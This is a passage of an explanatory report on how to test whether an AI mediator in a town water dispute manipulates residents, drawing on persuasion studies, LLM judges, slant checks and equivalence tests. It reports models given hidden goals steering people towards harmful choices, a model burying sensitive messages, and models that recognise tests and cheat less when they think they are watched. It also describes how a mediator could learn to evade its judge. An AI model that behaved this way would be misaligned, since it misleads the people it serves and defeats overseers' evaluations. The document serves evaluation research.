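Salvi and colleagues also told the assistant to hide its intent from some participants. This made the promotion harder to detect, but only 40.7% of that group chose a sponsored book, a smaller share than among participants who had been warned about the influence. This result counts against the view that manipulation depends on concealment, as does Barnhill's example of the father's guilt trip, which didn't depend on it.

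Sometimes the notice is accurate but too vague to help. "The mediator may refer to other residents' opinions" would be true whether the mediator reported a real majority or invented one. To disclose an invented majority properly, the organisers would have to say that it was false, which amounts to a correction.

### What remains after a correction

If the mediator has already misled people, telling them afterwards may not undo all of its influence. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or take a dollar, then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. Initially, 30% to 39% of participants kept the book, depending on the group. In the groups with a persuasive assistant, the share fell by about 5 percentage points after the disclosure, so most people who had kept their book still wanted it. The fall was just as large among those who had seen the "Sponsored"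 labels all along, which is another sign that they hadn't taken in the labels.

This is only weak evidence that influence survives a correction, because a sponsored book might have suited the reader well and the averages include people who had chosen an unsponsored one. Corrections did work in the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. How much influence remains after a correction probably depends on whether people have already found other reasons for their new view. A resident who had defended the cap at a public meeting, for example, might have found some.

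To measure how much influence remains after a lie is corrected, the tester needs a comparison group that never heard it. Suppose an honest version of the mediator moves residents by 9 points, and a version that falsely claims majority support moves them by 15. The tester then corrects the lie, and the second group's shift falls to 11 points. The lie had added 6 points, and 2 of them remain after the correction. The honest group would also need a debriefing of the same length and a second rating.

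### Can a mediator describe its own methods?

The quality of a full disclosure depends on how well it describes the mediator's methods. The mediator's instructions, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted on their card, are the easiest description to obtain. But Wardle and colleagues point out that researchers typically write only a paragraph or so of instructions, and that the model's choices in conversation come from patterns it learned in training, which nobody can simply look up.

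The facilitators in the charity-allocation experiments had instructions to stay neutral, but the researchers later found that they had steered participants. Reading those instructions would have reassured participants that no steering was taking place.

A mediator may be unable to describe its own methods accurately. Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, but this aim is not evidence that it does. Anthropic also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a red flag for manipulation, but this test misses a model that tends to phrase one side's case more clearly without detecting that it does so. The operator may also deliberately leave things out of its disclosures, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that these should be binding and open to audit.

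An incomplete notice would usually make the mediator look better than it is, because residents can't guard against a technique they haven't been told about. It would be safer for an outside tester to write the notice from transcripts of earlier sessions, and then check how well it describes the mediator. One way is to show people the residents' opinions from a new dispute and ask them to predict what the mediator will emphasise and omit, with half of them reading the notice first. If that half predicted no better than the other, they would have learned little about the mediator's methods from the notice, and a shift in residents' opinions that persisted despite the notice would not be evidence that the mediator's influence survives disclosure.

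## Can manipulative techniques be identified in what the mediator writes?

A tester can also look for manipulation in the transcripts. If the mediator tells a resident "You are the only one still holding this up", the message looks suspicious whether or not her rating changes. Reading transcripts takes less work than running an experiment, and testers can start before any real resident has used the system.

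Researchers usually start with a list of techniques, each with a definition and examples, and ask people to label a sample of messages. They then have a language model label the same sample and compare its labels with the human ones. If the labels agree well enough, this LLM judge labels all the messages, and the researchers report the share that contain each technique.

### Where the lists come from

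Computer scientists first made lists of techniques to detect propaganda in news articles and, later, persuasion in memes. MentalManip, a dataset from 2024, extended the approach to conversation, with about 13,000 annotations of film dialogue. Others have labelled courtroom transcripts, reality television and conversations written by chatbots. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) object in *The Hidden Puppet Master* that the labels in these collections are not linked to changes in the listener's beliefs. Manipulation in films is also likely to be more blatant than a mediator's.

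In 2024, Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues published a taxonomy of how generative AI can persuade and manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues took eight cues from it for the Google DeepMind study, after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt those around them, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

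### More cues, similar results

The DeepMind study tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and gave a rating from 0 to 100. They then learned more in one of three ways:

- They talked to the model, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
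- They talked to the model, which had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. It also had orders not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- They read information cards, which also favoured one side.

Afterwards, they gave a second rating and could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only on that subject. These are the results for public policy, with the outcome percentages calculated from the published counts.

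| | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model responses with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Opponents of the goal who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Others who moved at least halfway to full agreement | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

In the one subject where manipulative cues were counted, the model used them more than three times as often when it had instructions to manipulate, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the versions with and without those instructions. Across all subjects, the versions differed on 3 of 12 comparisons, all in the other two, finance and health.

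Because the researchers assigned people at random, this is good evidence that telling a model to use more cues doesn't automatically make it more persuasive, but it isn't evidence that the cues have no effect. The gap between 49% and 46% is compatible with no true difference or with one of nearly 10 percentage points. Using guilt and fear may also leave less room in the messages for good arguments, so the cues could have worked without changing the total effect.

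People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other people and institutions. Akbulut and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory and did not correct them for the number of tests. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a model may appeal to guilt because someone is resisting it. An experiment that randomly assigned which cue the model was told to use would help settle this.

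The 8.8% figure shows that a model can produce these cues without being told to. But that model was arguing for one side, which a mediator shouldn't do. In conversations with simulated participants where the model only had to help someone reach a decision, the judge found cues in 1.9% of responses. That is probably a closer comparison for a mediator, though simulated people may not be a good guide to real ones. When the model had a goal but no instruction to manipulate, cues appeared in 22.3% of its responses to simulated participants, compared with 8.8% for real ones.

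### How well do the labels agree?

To check the judge, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations on 499 model responses. The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labelled. It found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of its flags were correct.

Another, harder set used up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it left out obviously innocent messages. On this set, the updated judge agreed with human labellers only 57.3% of the time, and the labellers confirmed 69.9% of its flags.

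Experts then labelled a small number of the hard cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the lay labellers. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable notion of manipulation than lay people have. That conclusion seems too strong, because 0.15 is far closer to chance than to the 0.8 that researchers often want. Borderline messages may have no agreed answer for a judge to learn.

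Other teams have also had trouble getting consistent labels. In Shen and colleagues' study, two trained annotators chose the same tactic for only 55% of 98 messages (alpha 0.47). *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) had two people label 100 chatbot replies. Their agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 on kappa, a scale similar to alpha, while an LLM classifier's agreement with them ranged from 0.01 to 0.11.

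Smith and colleagues abandoned the classifier and instead had the chatbot record which tactic it planned to use before each reply. This worked because they had told the chatbot to choose from a list of tactics. The method would not detect slanted summaries from a mediator that had not planned to use a tactic.

People may find it easier to judge a whole conversation than a single message. When Shen and colleagues asked annotators to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly the AI had pursued a hidden agenda, their agreement (alpha) was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for how manipulative it had been. They rated only 17 conversations, and most of those AIs had been told to steer people, so the result may not carry over to subtler cases. Still, it is useful to ask whether a mediator was pushing people towards the cap, because it shouldn't do so by any method.

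### Why most flags may be false alarms

Even when a judge is fairly accurate, most of the messages it flags as manipulative can be innocent. Suppose the reservoir mediator sends 1,000 messages, of which 50 (5%) are manipulative. The judge flags 90% of the manipulative messages (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the innocent ones (its specificity).

The judge will flag 45 of the 50 manipulative messages and 95 of the 950 innocent ones, so only about 32% of the 140 flagged messages are manipulative. The measured rate of manipulation is 14%, nearly three times the true rate of 5%.

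The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common manipulation is and on the judge's specificity. These figures all assume 90% sensitivity.

| Messages that are manipulative | Flags that are correct, 90% specificity | Flags that are correct, 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 95% |
| 5% | 32% | 70% |
| 1% | 8% | 31% |

A judge that performs well on a model instructed to manipulate may therefore perform badly on a mediator that rarely does. In the DeepMind validation, 92.8% of the judge's flags were correct, but this figure has the same limitation. If the three published figures pool all the cues, nearly 40% of the clear examples must have contained a cue. If the error rates stayed the same but only 5% of messages were manipulative, about half the flags would be correct. The judge may do better on ordinary messages, since it flagged only 1.9% of responses in the neutral simulated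 conversations, and its false-alarm rate there can't have been much higher.

False alarms also accumulate over a session. If a resident receives ten innocent messages and the judge independently has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one is flagged. The judge could therefore find manipulation in about two-thirds of sessions even if the mediator never manipulates.

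A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the overall figure:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%, the true rate. But the result is very sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity were 88% instead of 90%, the same 14% of flags would imply a true rate of about 2.6%. The tester therefore has to measure specificity on a large number of innocent messages from mediators, not from campaigners or film characters.

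Comparisons between systems are safer than absolute rates. If the judge makes the same errors on both systems, the false alarms largely cancel out, so a mediator that gets three times as many flags as another on the same disputes probably uses more cues. People can also reread the flagged messages, which in the example means reading 140 messages rather than 1,000. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged messages to find out what the judge misses.

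### Do the techniques predict what happens to people?

Shen and colleagues tested this with 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who asked GPT-4o everyday questions about topics such as money, health and relationships. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful goal, such as steering the person towards spending, and in others a hidden prosocial goal, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. Its other instructions, including those on tactics, were the same in both cases. At each turn it received three tactics drawn at random from a list of 17 and could use one or none.

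With the same menu of tactics, beliefs moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the harmful goals (9.7 without personal information about the participant and 10.4 with it) but did not measurably move towards the prosocial ones (−2.8 and −0.4).

Shen and colleagues suggest that participants may already have agreed with many of the prosocial statements, which left little room to persuade them further, so we can't conclude that people are more easily persuaded of harmful things in general. The same problem arises with a mediator. Guilt-tripping residents who already rate the cap at 95 can hardly raise their support, even though the technique is the same as when it is used on residents with lower ratings.

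They also applied several existing detection methods to their conversations, including one based on MentalManip, and found that none tracked actual changes in belief well. Asking language models to predict the change directly worked better, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.46 between predicted and actual changes for four models. The models also knew each person's first rating, which may explain some of that success, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle regardless of the conversation.

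A system's record on one task is also a weak predictor of how it will behave on another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six language models through 13,590 simulated scenarios in six settings, including bargaining, sales and a hiring-style committee. In each of the first five settings, they ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when its instructions allowed it. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, close to zero, and four of the ten pairs of settings had negative correlations.

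With only six models, each correlation is very imprecise. The settings also measured different things, some only loosely related to manipulation. In a game about sharing resources, for example, the score was how little a model contributed to the common pool, which is selfish but not necessarily manipulative. Even so, a good score on a sales test is little reason to trust a mediator. The judge's cue rates should come from disputes like the ones the mediator will handle.

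### When good mediation looks like manipulation

Many of the eight cues have respectable relatives in a mediator's ordinary work. The messages in this table are invented.

| Cue | Probably manipulative | Possibly good mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "Your neighbours will suffer because of you." | "Two people in the other town wrote that they feel abandoned." |
| Appeal to fear | "Without the cap, the taps will run dry." | "You sound worried about a shortage. What worries you most?" |
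| Doubt in one's perception | "You can't trust your memory of last summer." | "The meter shows a smaller drop than you remember. Could both be right?" |
| Pressure to conform | "Everyone else has moved on." | "So far, 31 of the 40 residents support the cap." |
| False urgency | "This is your last chance to be heard." | "The council votes on Friday." |

A judge with a broad definition of manipulation could flag a mediator for acknowledging someone's fear, which may help her explain what she wants, and for pressing her on a weak point, which may spare her an unpleasant surprise later. Akbulut and colleagues define conformity pressure as pressure to follow the norms of another person or a group, and a resident could feel that pressure when she reads an accurate headcount.

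The judge is just as likely to make the opposite error and miss a real manipulation. "So far, 31 of the 40 residents support the cap" is an ordinary sentence if it is true, but seriously manipulative if only 14 do. The judge can't tell from the message alone. To check claims like this, it needs the residents' ratings, the council's calendar and the meter readings, but many LLM judges see only the conversation.

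Mediators also pass on other people's manipulation. If a resident writes that anyone who opposes the cap should be ashamed, and the mediator includes this in its summary, a judge may count it as the mediator's own appeal to guilt. Leaving the remark out might misrepresent how angry people are, while repeating it three times would give it more force than its author did. The coding scheme should record whether each cue came from a participant or the mediator.

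A tester can avoid some of these arguments by checking whether the mediator treats both sides alike. Suppose it questions the weak points of residents' opinions in 40% of its private messages to opponents of the cap and 10% of those to supporters. Each question may be fair, but the difference would still need an explanation. More errors in the opponents' figures could justify it, for example. Without a good explanation, the mediator is favouring one side, whether or not its questions count as manipulative.

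### Slant that no single message reveals

A mediator can mislead residents without writing a sentence that any judge would flag. It can leave out the farmers' best argument, always put the case for the cap first, or describe one side's views as "evidence" and the other's as "concerns". In the charity-allocation experiments, the facilitators repeated participants' unusual proposals, and each message accurately reported what someone had said.

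Finding this kind of slant requires comparing the mediator's input with its output. One of the simulated settings used by Zaman and colleagues is a useful example. A language model sorted an inbox of 20 messages for a manager, under hidden pressure to bury messages on a certain topic. The researchers knew which messages the manager ought to see. They scored each model by how much more often it misrouted messages on that topic than other messages, so a model that was merely careless would score near zero.

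Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero in nearly every version of the task. Llama 3.3 70B misrouted sensitive messages 72 percentage points more often than other messages when its instructions permitted this, and about 20 points more often when its instructions told it never to let the topic affect how it handled a message. No judge had to decide whether the models' wording was manipulative.

The same score would work for a mediator's summaries. Suppose the residents give 20 distinct arguments for the cap and 20 against it, and the draft includes 14 of those for and 8 of those against. The mediator has dropped 30% of the arguments for the cap and 60% of those against, a gap of 30 percentage points. In a single draft this could be chance, but if the gap stayed near 30 points over fifty disputes about water, it would be strong evidence of a slant.

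Somebody still has to decide whether a draft contains a given argument. An LLM judge can help, but people should check a sample of its answers. This is probably an easier question than whether a message is manipulative. The tester should compare arguments that similar numbers of residents made, since a point made by ten people deserves more space in the draft than a point made by one.

Other checks use the mediator as a kind of laboratory subject, with no residents present:

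- **Reverse the majority.** The tester draws opinions from the same pool to make one group with 15 supporters and 5 opponents, and another with 5 supporters and 15 opponents. An even-handed mediator should keep about as many of the minority's arguments in both cases. If supporters fare much better as a minority than opponents do, either the mediator favours them or their arguments are better, and a panel can rate the arguments separately.
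- **Shuffle the order.** The tester feeds in the same opinions in random order and records which side comes first in the draft. In 200 drafts, the case for the cap should come first about 100 times, give or take 14.
- **Swap the towns.** The tester exchanges the towns' names and leaves everything else alone. Any consistent change in how the mediator treats an argument must come from whose argument it thinks it is.

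Outsiders can help detect slant in the draft's wording. One group reads the draft, another reads the residents' original opinions, and both estimate what share of residents support the cap. If the true share is 50%, and readers of the draft guess 65% while readers of the originals guess 52%, the draft overstates support for the cap. This method works even if nobody can identify the phrase responsible.

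When the mediator talks to people privately, the tester also needs to compare what it told each of them. The mediator might tell each town that the other is about to agree. Either message could look like encouragement, but the ratings would show that both were false. Coben describes human mediators using a similar trick when they overstate progress to keep the parties talking.

The checks themselves can be tested by secretly instructing a copy of the mediator to play down arguments about farm incomes, then seeing whether they detect the slant. If they don't, a clean result for the ordinary mediator is little evidence that it is even-handed. Even checks that pass this test will reveal only a difference in treatment, and some differences are legitimate. A statement of common ground, for instance, is supposed to leave out points that only one side accepts, but it shouldn't leave out one side's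 objections and then describe the rest as common ground.

### Does it matter if the manipulation fails?

Counting manipulative cues is arguably useful even if they barely predict whether anyone changes their mind, because manipulation is a process harm, which is wrong even when it fails. A mediator that tells a farmer he is betraying his neighbours has broken its promise to leave the decision to him, even if he ignores the remark. It may also send the same message to someone who finds it harder to ignore.

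This reply is a good reason to measure what a mediator does as well as what it achieves, but it assumes that the flagged messages really are manipulative. A link between the labels and belief change would have been some independent evidence that the labels identify real manipulation. If a message can be manipulative without affecting anybody, the labels depend mostly on annotators agreeing about what manipulation looks like, so it matters more that they hardly agree on the borderline cases.

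A tester can identify manipulative techniques most convincingly from cues that can be checked against the facts. Inventing a majority or a deadline is wrong whether or not it works, and the tester can use the records to determine whether the mediator did so. When one expert reads a sentence as sympathy and another reads it as a guilt trip, the tester can report the disagreement but shouldn't turn it into a precise rate of manipulation.

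A rate may also not show how much each cue matters. One false headcount in the final draft, which every resident reads before voting, could do more damage than twenty clumsy appeals to guilt in private chats. The mediator could even halve its rate by doubling the number of messages it sends with greetings and thank-you notes. Testers should therefore publish the number of confirmed cues per session and quote the worst ones in full.

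## What evidence would support a claim that a mediator does not manipulate?

Different tests check for different faults, so a mediator can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the two towns try three mediators, with these invented results.

| Test | Honest but forgettable | Slanted but endorsed | Emotional but harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra shift compared with people who read the facts it passed on | 0 points | 1 point | 1 point |
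| Gap from the result of a balanced deliberation | 1 point | 7 points | 1 point |
| Share of the shift left after eight weeks | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| Residents who stand by the change after a review | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Share of the shift lost under full disclosure | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Messages flagged for manipulative cues | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Arguments dropped, for and against the cap | 30% and 30% | 30% and 60% | 30% and 30% |

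The forgettable mediator does badly only on durability, and the emotional one only on cues. The slanted mediator does badly on two of the seven tests, so an organiser who counted passes would put it just one test behind the others, and one who cared mainly about lasting changes that residents endorse would choose the slanted mediator.

The slanted mediator does well in the first row because the comparison group reads the same one-sided selection of facts. The slanted mediator's residents stand by their new views partly because people tend to defend a view once they hold it. The forgettable mediator's residents weighed sound arguments and then forgot them. Most of the flags on the emotional mediator are false alarms triggered by sentences such as "It sounds as though the dry summer frightened you".

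Averaging the tests into a single score would be a mistake, because a mediator that hides half of one side's case could still score well by being polite.

### Which results would count against the claim?

One confirmed falsehood can be enough to refute the claim that a mediator does not manipulate. If the records show that the mediator told residents about a majority that did not exist, it misled them, however well it did on everything else. The developer could still argue that such errors are rare, but that is a different claim, and supporting it requires measuring how often they occur.

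If the mediator has said nothing clearly false, the strongest evidence against the claim is several results that point to the same fault in the same direction. The slanted mediator drops more of the arguments against the cap, and its residents end up 7 points more favourable than people who deliberated with both sides' arguments available. If those residents also can't say what the cap would cost a farm, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. A large shift beyond what the evidence produces is also damaging if it shrinks much more under disclosure than the effect of a paper document does, and residents disown it after reading the transcript. A shift that fades or messages that are flagged would count for little on their own.

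Testers can double-count evidence, just as residents can. Two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 favouring manipulation, raise the probability of manipulation from 50% to 90%. If both tests mostly measure the same residents' annoyance with the mediator, the probability should rise only to about 75%.

Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones, because they support the developer's claim only if the tests would have caught a manipulative mediator. Evaluators can check this by running the same tests on a mediator known to manipulate.

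### Trying the tests on a known manipulator

A tester can check one test by planting a single fault, such as playing down farm incomes. To compare all the tests, the tester can build a balanced mediator and several manipulative ones from the same model. Each manipulative version has one fault, such as inventing majorities, using guilt or slanting summaries. The tester assigns groups to the versions at random, and the people who analyse the results don't know which version each group had. A test that gives all the versions similar scores doesn't detect those faults.

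*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much like this for one-to-one conversations, with 233 participants. They considered hypothetical problems about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem came with four options, one best and three harmful in some way. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

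The model had one of three sets of instructions. The neutral agent was told to give unbiased help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal. It earned 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. The third agent had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
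|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option: purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option: emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the agent helpful: purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the agent helpful: emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive: purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive: emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

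The abstract gives slightly different purchase figures (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden goal), but the gap is large either way.

People's decisions distinguished the agents well. With emotional problems, people were 3.3 times as likely to switch to a harmful option with the hidden-goal agent as with the neutral one. Helpfulness ratings were nearly useless for telling those two agents apart because they were almost identical (86.4% and 87.1%). Unprompted suspicion was a better indicator for purchases, but most people who talked to a manipulative agent never voiced any. All these percentages are rough because each agent had only about 40 participants per topic.

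The list of tactics didn't increase harmful switches, so a test that checks only for recognised psychological tactics could miss an agent that does as much harm without them.

This design needs one change to suit a mediator. The agents differed in both their methods and their goals, so the experiment can't show which of these a measure responds to. An agent that lied to steer people towards the best option would have scored very well. For the reservoir, the tester could use an honest and a manipulative version of the mediator that favour the cap, and an honest and a manipulative version that oppose it. A measure of manipulation should separate the honest versions from the manipulative ones whichever side they take. If it separates supporters of the cap from opponents instead, it is measuring which way the mediator steers people.

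Evaluators should also test several strengths of manipulation. Suppose the checks on summaries reliably detect a version that drops 30 percentage points more of one side's arguments, but not one that drops 10 points more. Finding no slant in the ordinary mediator would then rule out a 30-point slant, but a 10-point slant could have gone undetected.

Ethics limits how realistic these experiments can be. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't justify causing real harm in an experiment, so they used milder outcomes as an indicator. A planted manipulator in a mediation trial would also have to be mild.

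### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Developers will often want to report that their mediator's influence did not differ significantly from that of the evidence alone. The fewer participants a study has, the more likely it is to produce this result even when the mediator does have extra influence. Suppose the mediator moves people 5 points further than the evidence does, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points. A trial with 100 unconnected people in each arm would find no significant difference about 64% of the time.

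Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester assumes that the mediator has a sizeable excess effect until the data show otherwise. The procedure is:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, which is the smallest excess shift that would matter. Here it is 2 points in either direction.
2. Test whether the excess is below +2, and separately whether it is above −2, each with a 5% risk of error.
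3. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the excess to lie between −2 and +2.

An estimate of 0.5 points would pass with an interval from −0.6 to 1.6 but fail with an interval from −4 to 5, although neither result is significantly different from zero. A very large study might find an excess of 1 point with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6, which would mean that the mediator has a real excess effect smaller than the margin.

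The number of people needed in each arm is

n = 2 × σ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the shifts and Δ is the margin. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of error, and the 1.282 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the true excess is zero. With σ = 22 and Δ = 2, this is 2 × 484 × 8.57 / 4, or about 2,070 people per arm.

That sample size assumes that participants never meet. If they meet in groups of five, the design effect of 2.2 raises it to about 4,560 people, or 912 groups, per arm. Two arms need over 9,000 people, compared with 5,734 in all the original Habermas Machine experiments.

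Even then, if a mediator's true excess were 1 point, the study would have only a little over a 40% chance of showing that it was below 2. Adjusting for people's first ratings can help by lowering the standard deviation. Because the required sample size is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, lowering the standard deviation from 22 to about 15.6 would halve the sample.

The comparison group should read all the evidence the mediator had. Otherwise, the slanted mediator in the first table could easily pass. The average excess could also be near zero if a mediator pushes one town 10 points up and the other 10 points down, so the tester should check each town separately, which again requires more people.

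The same reasoning applies to a search that finds nothing. If a tester checks 300 randomly chosen sessions and finds none in which the mediator invented a majority, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions checked, at 95% confidence). At that rate, the mediator would invent a majority in about 100 of every 10,000 sessions.

### How small a bias matters?

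The 2-point margin is a judgement about how large an effect would matter. Two points out of 100 may be trivial in a single discussion, but may matter if the same mediator serves thousands of towns or if people keep influencing one another afterwards.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026; shorter version at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) studies how such biases build up. The researchers first asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. The models were told to preserve the meaning of the original text, but they tended to shift the opinion it expressed. One of Google's Gemma models moved posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism.

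They then modelled a social network in which an AI rewrites what people say before others see it. At each step, people form a new opinion by averaging their original opinion with the rewritten opinions of those around them. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is balanced, the long-run effect on average opinion is

long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

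Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people keep giving to their original opinion. The AI moves each expressed opinion a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a position it treats as neutral.

Suppose average support for the cap is 40, the AI's neutral position is 60, and the AI moves each message a tenth of the way there (m = 0.9), for a one-off bias of 2 points. If λ = 0.3, people take on 70% of that bias in the first round, or 1.4 points. They then write from a slightly higher starting point, the AI moves their messages again, and average support eventually settles 3.8 points above the original 40. The final rise is 9.5 points if people are less stubborn (λ = 0.1) and 1.8 points, slightly less than the one-off bias, if they are more stubborn (λ = 0.5).

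In simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with AI rewriting the posts of 60% of them, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

These results come from a model, and nobody has yet observed the effect in a real population. The amplification also depends on the AI rewriting people's messages repeatedly. A mediator used for one session would not produce it, but one that a council uses every month might. If it did, the margin on the one-off excess would have to be about 1 point to keep the long-run shift below 2 points, given an amplification of 1.9. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample, to roughly 18,200 people per arm in groups of five.

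Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that models' bias as editors was only moderately correlated (0.41) with the opinions they gave when asked directly. On atheism, the models gave positive opinions but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction. A developer therefore can't show that a mediator is even-handed by asking for its opinion on water policy.

### Would the result hold outside the test?

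Even if a mediator passed every test, the results might not hold for other people or other questions. In most of the experiments, participants had little at stake. Sabour and colleagues' participants were choosing for an imaginary customer, and Akbulut and colleagues' participants could at most donate part of a bonus. Farmers deciding about their own water might resist a slanted summary much more strongly, or be much easier to frighten.

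The participants also tend to take online studies for money. They are used to reading text on a screen and answering questions about it, and they don't have to live with the other participants afterwards. Results may not carry over between countries either, since Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between the UK, the US and India. Simulated participants can help a tester find problems cheaply, but in the same study the model used manipulative cues far more often with them than with real people.

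The mediator may change as well. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the "Explain this post" feature on X, which uses the model Grok to add context to other people's posts. On posts about abortion, Grok backed up pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95% interval 9 to 38). They traced this to one of four guidelines in X's instructions, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant. An operator could add or remove a similar bias in a mediator by editing one sentence, so testers should report the exact model and instructions with their results and rerun the less demanding checks whenever either changes.

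#### Models that recognise tests

A mediator might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

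Several models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the pair correctly 76% to 89% of the time, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Because the models were asked directly, these results measure what they can recognise, which may be more than they usually think about.

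Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.

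Other evidence is more worrying. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, on the effect of adding a line saying that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's hardly changed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice it made, but that the company gave little indication of how the behaviour changed.

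None of these experiments was about manipulation or mediation, but they suggest a simple check. The tester could tell the mediator in some sessions that it is being tested for manipulation, in others that it is being tested for writing quality, and in the rest nothing. If its summaries are more even-handed when it is told that the test is for manipulation, the ordinary results can't be taken at face value. Reading the mediator's reasoning might also help, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

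Trials with real residents have an advantage over simulations and artificial tasks because the mediator receives much the same input as in ordinary use. Checking a random sample of real sessions, with the residents' consent, would be better still.

#### When the test becomes the target

Publishing a test lets others check it, but also lets developers train on it. Suppose a judge catches 45 of a mediator's 50 manipulative messages. If the developer penalises the mediator for every flag, the mediator may stop manipulating people, or it may learn to write 50 manipulative messages that the judge doesn't catch. The mediator would get the same good score either way. Even an honest developer could end up with a mediator that evades the judge, because repeatedly choosing the version with the fewest flags is also a way of training on the judge.

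An outside tester can reduce the problem by publishing the method but keeping some of the disputes, planted faults and judges secret, and replacing them regularly. Developers should also say which tests they used in training or in choosing between versions. Results from new groups of people are harder to train on than a judge's labels, because collecting each round takes time and money. But developers can still train on them, and a mediator trained on residents' endorsement after a review would probably be one that people endorse.

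### What the law and developers ask for

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Somebody puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
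- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

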